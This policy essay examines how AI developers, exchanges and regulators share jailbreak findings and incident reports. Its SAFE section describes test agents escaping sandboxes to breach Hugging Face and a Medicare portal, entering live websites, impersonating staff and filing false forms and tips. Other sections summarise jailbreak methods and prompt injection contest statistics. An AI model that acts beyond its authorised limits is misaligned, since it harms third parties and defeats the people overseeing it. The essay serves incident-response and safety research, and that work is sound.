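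A repository suggests that members share collections of working examples, which is far more than CERT/CC publishes and probably more than most finders would send to a dozen companies. The main attraction of a closed exchange is that a developer can give a rival the exact prompt, knowing who will read it and how they have agreed to use it.

None of these publications gives the number of findings shared, the time taken to warn other members, or the time those members took to respond. None identifies a jailbreak that one member fixed because another had reported it. The statements about improvements may well be true, but they come from an organization that the members support, and outsiders cannot check them.

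The clearest documented examples are older than the agreement. The Forum says it held preliminary briefings on Anthropic's publication of several jailbreaks and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users, and helped to notify researchers at other companies. In April 2024, Anthropic published "many-shot jailbreaking", a technique that exploits models' ability to read very long prompts, and wrote that it had briefed other AI developers in advance. Because Anthropic also made the flaw public, outsiders could judge what the developers had been told about.

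The exchange might also limit the effect of the biology bounties' confidentiality rules. A finder who jailbreaks GPT-5.6 may not be free to warn Google, but OpenAI could share the jailbreak with Google through the Forum. If it routinely does so, the strict agreements leave a smaller gap in information sharing than Barton-Cooper and Gleave fear, at least among the six members. Finders can't know whether OpenAI does this, but it could reassure them by promising in the bounty's terms to notify other affected developers.

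### Who is left out

The Inception jailbreak affected eight services. Five belong to Forum members, while DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral AI are outside the Forum. CERT/CC notified the companies behind those three, but its list omits Microsoft, which the Forum could have reached. A finder or Forum member with a universal jailbreak would do well to report it through both CERT/CC and the Forum.

In its February update, the Forum said it planned to test sharing with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still working on this expansion and was also exploring exchanges with governments. Adding SpaceXAI or Mistral would partly close the gap in coverage. Admitting Chinese developers would be much harder politically, even though the Inception jailbreak also worked on DeepSeek.

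Each new member also increases the risk that a working jailbreak will leak. Most of the reuse in Chen and colleagues' online game came from players who were already active attackers, so choosing members carefully should reduce this risk more than capping their number. New members could start with descriptions and detection rules, then receive exact prompts once they had shown that they could store them safely.

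Deployers are outside the exchange. The bank depends on its developer to respond to a confidential warning by improving the model or notifying customers. If the developer does neither, the bank won't know that the developer was warned. Independent testers, also outside the exchange, can report to a member but cannot see whether the report goes any further.

Secrecy also gives the six members an advantage over smaller competitors, which have to find the same jailbreaks themselves or buy them from a company like 0DIN. The restriction to safety uses makes that advantage less troubling than one gained by exchanging commercial plans, but safer models are easier to sell. The Forum could occasionally send outsiders a short warning, marked TLP:GREEN or TLP:CLEAR, without revealing any prompts.

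### Exchanges with wider membership

Two American projects are open to a broader range of organizations. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies that build or use AI can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency and its industry partners, and includes checklists of what to report. CISA can verify the information and pass it on with a TLP label. The bank could report this way as easily as a developer could.

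The playbook depends on CISA, which now has fewer resources. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts to its staff and funding. A company that sends CISA a finding in confidence immediately bears the risk of sharing it, but gets little in return if no one there has time to act on it.

MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 with more than 15 companies. Anyone can submit an incident through a website, and MITRE considers organizations for membership when they do. Members receive protected, anonymized data about incidents at other organizations. This addresses the free-rider problem by giving companies a reason to contribute before they can read what others have sent. But a careful company that has had no incidents may find it harder to join, even though the warnings could help it prevent them.

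MITRE's initiative concentrates on events in systems already in use, so it suits the bank's finding, which came from a test, less well. The Forum recommends voluntary exchanges for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report to the authorities.

### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI. It gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. The AI-ISAC would help the industries that run essential services warn each other about threats to AI security. All earlier ISACs serve an industry, not a technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the new one could deal with both flaws in AI models and attackers who use AI.

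Progress has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a "pre-decisional" draft memo was passing between government departments and that there was no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials did not want to duplicate exchanges that companies already had.

The White House has since created other bodies with overlapping tasks. In July it set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software vulnerabilities they find and avoid duplicating each other's work (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group mainly deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not flaws in the AI itself.

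In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and infrastructure operators on AI's security risks (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA, the agency that had been developing the AI-ISAC, was absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts warned that this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). It is unclear whether the AI-ISAC will still open or the newer groups will take over its work.

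The technology industry's existing center, the IT-ISAC, argued from the start that a new one was unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* compares AI to phishing and other tools that attackers use, none of which has its own ISAC. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats, the government can already send them secret information, and each industry's center knows how a threat affects its own members. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating institutions from scratch. Both speak for organizations that a new center might compete with, but setting up an ISAC does take years, as FS-ISAC's early trouble with reluctant banks suggests.

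The comparison with phishing works for attackers who use AI to write better scam emails, but less well for a flaw inside a model. One model may serve a bank, a hospital and a power company, and none of their ISACs has engineers who can rerun a jailbreak on a dozen models to see which are affected. The developers have those engineers, but their exchange is closed to the bank and the hospital.

A small technical team could fill this gap without becoming another membership body. It would receive findings from any ISAC or the Forum, test which models and tools each one affects, send the exact prompt to their makers, and write a plain warning for the existing centers to distribute. The bank's finding would then reach hospitals that use the same tool library through a center they already trust, and the warning wouldn't have to mention a bank.

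## The Hugging Face breach and the proposed SAFE exchange

An exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's depends on companies knowing they have something to share. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in its own systems but didn't know that anyone else had been affected.

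Two weeks after the companies worked out what had happened, a group of technology firms including Hugging Face proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The exchange would collect reports of such events and draw lessons from them.

### Two halves of an investigation

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got out and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13 while looking for the answers to the test.

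| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders | Agents in the test were behaving suspiciously inside the research network |
| July 5 | OpenAI's responders | An unauthorized user had administrator control of a software tool in that network |
| July 6 | JFrog, the tool's maker | Its product had a flaw |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
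| By July 16 | Law enforcement and the public | The break-in, but not who was behind it |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |

Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data, and promised to contact anyone affected. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face had already closed the weak points that let the agents in, so it could describe them in general terms without much risk.

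OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the hacking test, and they began shutting it down. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server. With both sets of evidence, the companies could be much surer of the connection than either could have been alone.

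Once OpenAI saw the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. The harmful delay came earlier, when on-call staff responded to the June 27 alert by advising that the test didn't need to stop. After the more serious discovery on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline and made repairs, then resumed its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

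JFrog learned about the flaw in its product within a day, because security teams have a routine for reporting software flaws. OpenAI had no equally clear routine for agents that took over a tool during a test, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the behavior meant. OpenAI is now defining severity levels that trigger escalation. It also plans to decide in advance who can stop a test and who coordinates warnings to affected parties.

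Hugging Face was not yet a victim on July 5, so OpenAI had nobody there to warn. Keeping the test switched off would have helped more than any disclosure rule.

### Warning a victim, teaching an industry

A victim needs a private message as soon as possible, even if parts of it turn out to be wrong. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents held, which accounts they had used and whom to call at OpenAI. Other developers needed to know why OpenAI's controls had failed and how to check their own. Those answers take longer to establish and can usually wait until the victim is safe.

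OpenAI had warned Hugging Face by July 20, but AI executives were still pressing OpenAI for details on July 24. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the investigation was ongoing. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review. By July 29, according to Fortune, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first statement.

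In those updates, OpenAI (2026) also said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. In its later technical report, it called one of these companies "Organization 1". It named JFrog and Modal, a hosting company, which confirmed that its platform had not been compromised. Naming a company whose customers have left passwords in public does little for the company or for readers.

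Hugging Face's revisions to its own account show why a public report needs more time than a private warning. Dubach traces these revisions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The July 27 reconstruction added a timeline and findings about customer content, and later edits corrected the length of the attack and the description of the datasets. On July 30, Hugging Face also corrected its account to say that the maintainers of the hacking test, ExploitGym, had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. Errors about who was involved can hurt bystanders, so they matter more than a wrong date.

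Even an early, incomplete announcement can help other companies find similar incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. On July 31, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack reached a real cybersecurity company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Other developers could start looking without knowing the method, because they needed to know only that a supposedly isolated test had reached the internet.

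Fuller lessons still depended on what OpenAI chose to investigate. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to review the models' behavior. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but argues that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

### Months instead of days

Some victims waited much longer than Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

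A three-month gap between an event and a company's report of it can mean that the company didn't notice the event, or that it noticed and didn't tell anyone. Better monitoring fixes the first problem, and a deadline for warning victims fixes the second. A company that reports late should therefore say both when the event happened and when its staff recognized it.

Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious incidents in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

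In another case, a Claude model submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

The limited apparent harm doesn't excuse these delays, because Anthropic couldn't tell from its own logs whether a detective had spent a day on the false tip. Only the police could check that, and they needed to know which tip was false. A company that waits to establish serious harm before warning people may be waiting for information that only the victim has.

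### What the SAFE draft asks for

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27 to develop open security tools for AI. The alliance published the SAFE draft on August 4, with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat leading the drafting. By then it had more than 120 members, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

The draft covers incidents in agents' use of real systems more than weaknesses found on purpose. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three events that members would have to report:

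- an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorization
- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it isn't authorized

Members would also report certain near misses. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", according to the draft. Neither an innocent explanation nor an operator's belief that the agent was in a simulation would exempt an event from reporting. That rule would cover both the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

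To show how the deadlines would work, suppose the testing firm in the running example belongs to SAFE and mistypes the address it controls. The bank's agent then sends real customers' records to a stranger.

| Deadline | What SAFE would expect | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell affected organizations | The firm tells the bank which records left, when, and where they went |
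| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible data exposure | The bank tells those customers |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report | The firm describes the mistake, the type of agent and the tool library |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | A short account without the bank's name or the exact prompt |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs | Whether the library has a fixed version, and how often the attack still works |

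Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day publication is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that SAFE would respect existing contracts. So the firm would still need the bank's permission to send its confidential report. The contract clause suggested earlier gives the bank ten working days to read a report before it goes out, which is far too long for SAFE, so a testing contract needs a separate, faster rule for accidents.

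SAFE would then look for failures that recur across many reports. Its reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, monitoring, and human decisions, as well as whether a cloud or testing company had undermined a control that others relied on. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists possible recommendations for agents that reach real systems by accident, such as blocking network access by default and stopping an agent automatically when its permitted targets are unclear. Such advice helps other companies without giving them a working attack.

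SAFE has advanced slowly. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over governance of the Open Secure AI Alliance on September 2. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a request for comments, so the proposed deadlines do not yet bind anyone.

### The evidence members would keep

Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, tool calls, software versions, permissions, credentials, human approvals and a complete timeline. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

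Detailed records help investigators, much as flight recorders do. OpenAI and Hugging Face could match their cases only because both had kept them. But these records contain nearly everything that makes a finding dangerous to share, including working attacks, passwords and the client's setup. Members can keep them without handing them over, and most reports could go to SAFE as summaries. Boitano wants security experts to have access to the "flight recorders" after an accident. It would be better for the experts to examine the records on the member's own computers than to build a central collection that attackers could target.

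Investigators may also have trouble analyzing the evidence. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models on its log of more than 17,000 events, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

### Would SAFE have helped in July?

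OpenAI's actual disclosures would have met most of SAFE's deadlines. With July 20 as the starting date, OpenAI told the victim the same day and published a preliminary account the next day, 29 days before the deadline. A confidential report to SAFE would have been due on July 24.

SAFE might have made a difference on July 5. If the takeover of the software tool counted as a reportable near miss, OpenAI would have owed SAFE a report by July 9, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. SAFE's staff probably would not have read the report, understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop within two days, but having to write it might have alerted someone with the authority to stop the test. Whether the takeover would count depends largely on how the final rules define a near miss inside a company's own network, because the listed events concern other organizations' systems and confidential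 information.

When the clock starts matters just as much. If it starts when a company recognizes an incident, a company that doesn't check its logs can delay indefinitely without being late, but if it starts when the incident happens, a company can miss the deadline before it knows about the incident. A sensible rule would count from the first credible alert and require members to review their agents' logs at fixed intervals.

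SAFE could also match victims with the developers responsible, which nobody did in July. A victim often has clues, such as server names and accounts, that it can't interpret but the responsible developer would recognize. Hugging Face could have sent such clues to an exchange, which could then have asked every developer to search its own logs. An ISAC can do something similar within an industry, but here the victim and the developer need a common channel. This works only if the developers answer, and an exchange without OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to contact them as non-members.

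Those three companies are also not the only possible culprits. Matias and Zhang point out that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many built for business use. The operator of such an agent may be a small firm that has never heard of SAFE. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the model's developer may have no logs to search.

### What aviation does differently

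The Linux Foundation cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in US aviation use it to report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. They send their reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away their licenses.

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can file a report with NASA that includes a name and telephone number. NASA's analysts may call with questions, then remove the identifying details before the report enters the database. They return the part with the pilot's name as proof of filing. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will usually waive the penalty as long as the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was not deliberate and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation,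 but its regulations forbid it to use the NASA report as evidence in an enforcement case.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, using flight recorders among other evidence, and a federal statute restricts the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. ASRS mainly collects near misses, which doesn't require flight recorders.

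SAFE's supporters tend to blend these two systems. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a way to analyze flight accidents, and Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows the NASA system but also cited the flight recorder. The Hugging Face breach would count as an accident under aviation's rules, so OpenAI could not have gained immunity by filing a confidential report about it, and the victim could still have sued.

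The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that systems with a similar mixture, which confuse information sharing with formal incident reporting, can be hard to enforce and can damage trust. SAFE would do better with one procedure for breaches, with firm deadlines and named companies, and a separate one for near misses, with an independent custodian that removes names before anyone else reads a report.

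That custodian does not exist yet. The draft calls for neutral governance and would let government agencies take part only as "non-controlling observers". But the alliance's members sell security products and AI services to one another, and some of them compete. NASA doesn't sell aircraft and can't punish pilots, so pilots have little to fear from it. The Linux Foundation is more neutral than Nvidia, but it depends on member companies. A university group or a government research agency would be closer to NASA's position.

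Reports would also be harder to anonymize than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but a report about an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skill could fit only a handful of developers.

### Near misses that both sides publish

In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break in and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice got back to the live one. Nobody was harmed in the incident.

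Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recounts that both organizations published reports on the same day, though no law required it. Trajectory's report included the embarrassing detail that oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor agents during a test and report fully afterward.

According to Neely, both sides were candid because each was certain the other would publish. That is plausible, but it limits how far the example applies, because many near misses have only one witness. On June 27, for example, nobody outside OpenAI could see that its agents were misbehaving, so nobody else could have revealed it.

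Under SAFE, the Trajectory case might count as a full incident because the agents kept returning to a live target after their operator tried to redirect them. The missing manager is a cause that would never appear in a list of software flaws, but every testing firm can learn from it.

### Evidence that a court can demand

SAFE has no formal safe harbor. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish argues that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the records a member keeps to help others learn. In US lawsuits, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery.

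This changes less for a serious breach than TinyFish suggests. A company that expects a lawsuit must already preserve relevant evidence and can be penalized for destroying it. OpenAI could hardly have deleted its logs after Hugging Face went to law enforcement. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record still expected questions about liability (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

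The lack of protection would do the most harm to the reporting of near misses. Near misses rarely lead to lawsuits on their own, because nobody has suffered a loss. But if a company reports in June that its agents have escaped their limits, and in July the agents damage somebody's systems, the June report becomes evidence that the company had a warning and carried on. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against writing the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raised the same concern about written records of a model's risks.

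Removing names at SAFE would still leave the originals in the company's files, where a court order can reach them. ASRS has less of this problem because a pilot's report is a personal account rather than a full set of company records, and NASA keeps no names that a court could demand.

A company that gives its investigation to an exchange may also lose legal protection for that work. CrowdStrike, which helped draft SAFE, worked on OpenAI's investigation as an expert assisting the company's lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way because courts protect some work done for lawyers from discovery. The 2015 information-sharing act covers the sharing, but it would not protect a company from being sued over the breach itself.

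Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Nvidia led the drafting, though, and the developers with the most to lose in court had not joined. But earlier voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

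SAFE can probably work without new legal protection for incidents that the victim already knows about or will soon discover. A company gains little by hiding such an incident, and a prompt warning may reduce both the damage and the victim's eventual legal claim. But SAFE will probably receive few honest reports of near misses that only one company has seen.

Congress could protect those reports without shielding companies from their victims' lawsuits. One model is a 2005 patient safety law that keeps hospitals' confidential safety analyses out of most lawsuits but leaves patients' original medical records available to the court. A similar rule for AI would protect the report to SAFE and SAFE's analysis, while leaving the agent's logs available to anyone with a valid claim. CSET's findings on health care suggest that this protection might not be enough, so SAFE would also need clear definitions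 and a standard form.

Another useful practice in aviation is accepting reports from individuals. SAFE's duties fall on organizations, so an engineer who sees a worrying alert still depends on managers and lawyers to pass it on. A confidential channel for employees, with protection against dismissal, might have allowed someone to report the June 27 alert before the agents reached anyone else's systems. The channel would need strict limits on logs and credentials, since an employee who uploads them to help prevent an accident could expose a client.

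## Publishing statistics instead of individual findings

A company that reports a near miss to an exchange like SAFE may create evidence for a future plaintiff, and a report with enough detail to be useful may also reveal who sent it. An exchange can avoid part of this problem by publishing only totals. Suppose a testing firm announces, with its clients' consent, that it hijacked 11 of the 40 support agents it tested last year. Other companies learn that the weakness is common, but not how the attacks worked or whose agents failed. They can't use the figure to repair a particular flaw, but they can use it to decide what to test first, and a series of such figures can show whether safeguards are improving.

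### How Verizon counts breaches

The telecommunications company Verizon has published 19 editions of its statistics on data breaches. For the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, supplied data on more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone unauthorized. The victims were in 145 countries.

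Verizon combines the data using a shared format called VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. A VERIS record has fields for who caused the incident, what they did, which asset they affected and how they harmed it. The values come from fixed lists. For example, actions fall into seven broad types: malware, hacking, social attacks, misuse, physical actions, errors and environmental events.

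Verizon codes its own paid investigations in VERIS, and some partners do the same. Other partners use their own format, and Verizon converts their records. It tells all contributors to leave out anything that might identify an organization or person, so Verizon should never receive most victims' names. This is safer than collecting the names and deleting them later. Software then checks the records for errors, and Verizon asks partners about odd results. Most incidents need at least seven details across 34 fields to enter the analysis.

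If a criminal used the running example's attack on the bank, the VERIS record might list an outside attacker, hacking, a server and a loss of confidentiality. The breach would count toward the 1,300 breaches at financial and insurance companies in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*. Attackers got into these companies through software vulnerabilities in 22 percent of cases, phishing in 20 percent and misused login details in 15 percent. A bank can use these figures to plan its defenses without knowing who the victims were.

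The testing firm's finding would not count, because Verizon requires an actual loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak that only produces weapon instructions would not count either, for much the same reason that it fits badly in the CVE catalog. An AI version of VERIS would need to accept both kinds of finding and record the model version and number of attempts. FLARE-AI's machine-readable form would be a good starting point.

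### Who is missing from the count

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, appeared in 48 percent of the breaches in the Verizon report. In an appendix to the report, Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist, warns against reading this figure as a company's chance of a ransomware attack. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, the record is good enough and a contributor has access to that record. The figure therefore excludes companies that stopped an attack or never detected one.

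Verizon acknowledges that its sample is biased. Breaches that are already public are more likely to enter the data than classified ones, and common attacks such as ransomware may be overrepresented. The margin of error for breaches, ±0.9 percentage points, covers only random variation, so adding more records from the same contributors would shrink it without removing the bias.

Verizon also does not analyze groups of fewer than five cases, and it gives no counts or percentages for groups of fewer than 30. These rules are meant to prevent weak conclusions, but they also protect victims, because a table showing one breached hospital in a small region would make that hospital easy to identify.

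### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* documents universal jailbreaks in every system tested, so a table of passes and failures would show no progress. But the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find universal jailbreaks rose from minutes to several hours.

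This is a good statistic to publish because it measures progress without revealing anything about the jailbreaks. However, the factor of 40 compares only two of the models AISI has tested since November 2023, and the institute found such increases only for certain models and types of request. If the testers became more skilled between the two tests, the figure understates how much the safeguards improved.

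Several hours is still not much work for a determined attacker, and the figure doesn't cover people who copy a jailbreak someone else posted.

AISI does not name the two models when it describes this result, but people who follow AI releases could use the six-month gap to draw up a short list of candidates.

### Two public competitions

Public competitions produce much more data. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held one with AISI in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Gray Swan hid the models' names during the contest so that participants could not pick a target by reputation (Gray Swan, 2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) then reported results for named models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

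Dziemian and colleagues analyzed the successor, a prompt injection competition. They named all 13 models, including three from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and several open-weight models.

| | 2025 competition | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
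| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Scenarios in which a model failed | All 44, for every model | From 13 of 37 (Claude Opus 4.5) to all 37 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Attack data withheld | Most of the 4,700 attacks chosen for a benchmark | Nearly everything except 95 attacks on Qwen |

The organizers of the 2025 competition planned to publish its test scenarios but keep a private leaderboard, partly to prevent misuse of the attacks. They also didn't want developers to train models to resist those particular attacks and then claim a general improvement. The successor's organizers released the test software without most of the attack texts, so other researchers can run their own attacks in the same scenarios.

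Naming the models was fairly harmless because the scenarios were invented and involved no client's system. A testing firm that publishes results from real clients could also name the model but describe the clients only by type.

Results from a single contest also go out of date quickly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the prompt injection arena has run repeatedly since late 2025, including rounds in June, July and August 2026. Repeated contests could show a trend if the organizers report each round the same way.

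### How a success rate misleads

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall success rate of 12.7 percent, which is the share of user sessions in which an attack worked. A session can include many attempts, and dividing successes by attempts instead gives a rate of about 3.4 percent. Because every model failed repeatedly in every scenario, someone could also correctly describe the result as a 100 percent success rate.

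Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2 percent for the later competition. Per attempt, the rate hardly changed between the two competitions, so the difference between the published rates of 12.7 and 3.2 percent doesn't show that agents became four times as safe. Even the per-attempt comparison is weak, because the models and tasks were different and most attacks in the later competition also had to stay hidden from the user.

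Requiring attacks to stay hidden substantially lowers the official success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but its official rate was 8.5 percent because in roughly half of those cases its final answer revealed the attack or failed another test. A user who reads "I have transferred the money" in the final answer will know about the attack but may not get the money back.

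A low rate per attempt can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5 percent. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At Gemini's 8.5 percent attack success rate, eight independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and contestants knew more about their targets than most attackers would, so these figures are not forecasts for the bank. But a deployer whose agent reads thousands of documents a day needs to consider the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

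### What to publish with the number

A count of jailbreaks can mislead unless it is published with the hours spent testing. Suppose Developer A reports 12 universal jailbreaks in a year after 2,000 hours of testing, and Developer B reports three after 100 hours. Testers needed about 167 hours per jailbreak at A and 33 at B, even though B's lower count makes it look safer. If customers see only the counts, they will punish A for testing more, which gives A a reason to test less the next year.

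Published counts should also include a measure of severity. In the successor competition, hiding an email about an important deadline and planting a backdoor in a company's software each counted as one success. Both are harmful, but most companies would consider the backdoor much worse. Publishing separate totals for each level of a scale like Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity would prevent many minor findings from obscuring a few critical ones, or the reverse.

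Model versions matter because results can change greatly between them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. A single figure for "Gemini" would not have shown this difference. Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage, however, because it was not in the competition and nobody had designed attacks specifically for it. Settings matter too. On Kimi K2, 35 percent of the attacks worked when the model answered directly and 30 percent when it reasoned first.

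The publisher should also give the test date, since hosted models change and attackers keep learning.

Finally, readers need to know how the attackers worked. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. A buyer who saw only the single-message results might choose the wrong model for a support agent that holds long conversations.

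Published statistics don't need to include the exact prompt or a client's name. A useful entry could read, "In October 2026, 34 of 1,000 prompt injection attempts on model version 4.1 succeeded, and six of those exposed customer data."

### Finding one company in a total

Removing names protects contributors much less when there are only a few of them. Suppose five AI developers report a total of 60 findings for the first quarter. A sixth developer then joins and submits its findings for that quarter, and the exchange republishes the total as 75. Anyone who compares the two totals can work out that the newcomer had 15 findings, which neither total reveals by itself.

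The developers can learn even more because they know their own numbers. A developer that reported 40 of the original 60 knows that the other four had only 20 between them. If four of the five pool their numbers, they can calculate the fifth developer's exactly.

Leaving out a small category doesn't necessarily conceal its count. Suppose the exchange sorts the 60 findings into four types of attack, publishes counts of 20, 18 and 15 for three of them, and hides the fourth because all its findings come from a single developer. A reader can subtract the three published counts from 60 and get seven. To prevent this, the exchange would also have to hide a second category or the total.

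California's anonymized annual report on AI incidents could have the same problem if few developers file reports.

### Adding noise to a total

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit what a published number reveals about any one contributor. The publisher adds a random amount, called noise, to the true total. The noise must be large enough that the published number would be almost as likely if any single contributor had not taken part.

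A privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), defines "almost as likely". Adding or removing one contributor may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which is about 2.718 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

NIST explains how to choose the amount. The publisher draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centered on zero and makes large values increasingly unlikely. Its scale depends on how much one contributor can change the answer. In a count of people, one person can change the total by only one. A developer can add many findings, so the exchange has to set a limit. If it counts at most 50 findings per developer, then

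noise scale = 50 ÷ ε = 50 ÷ 1 = 50

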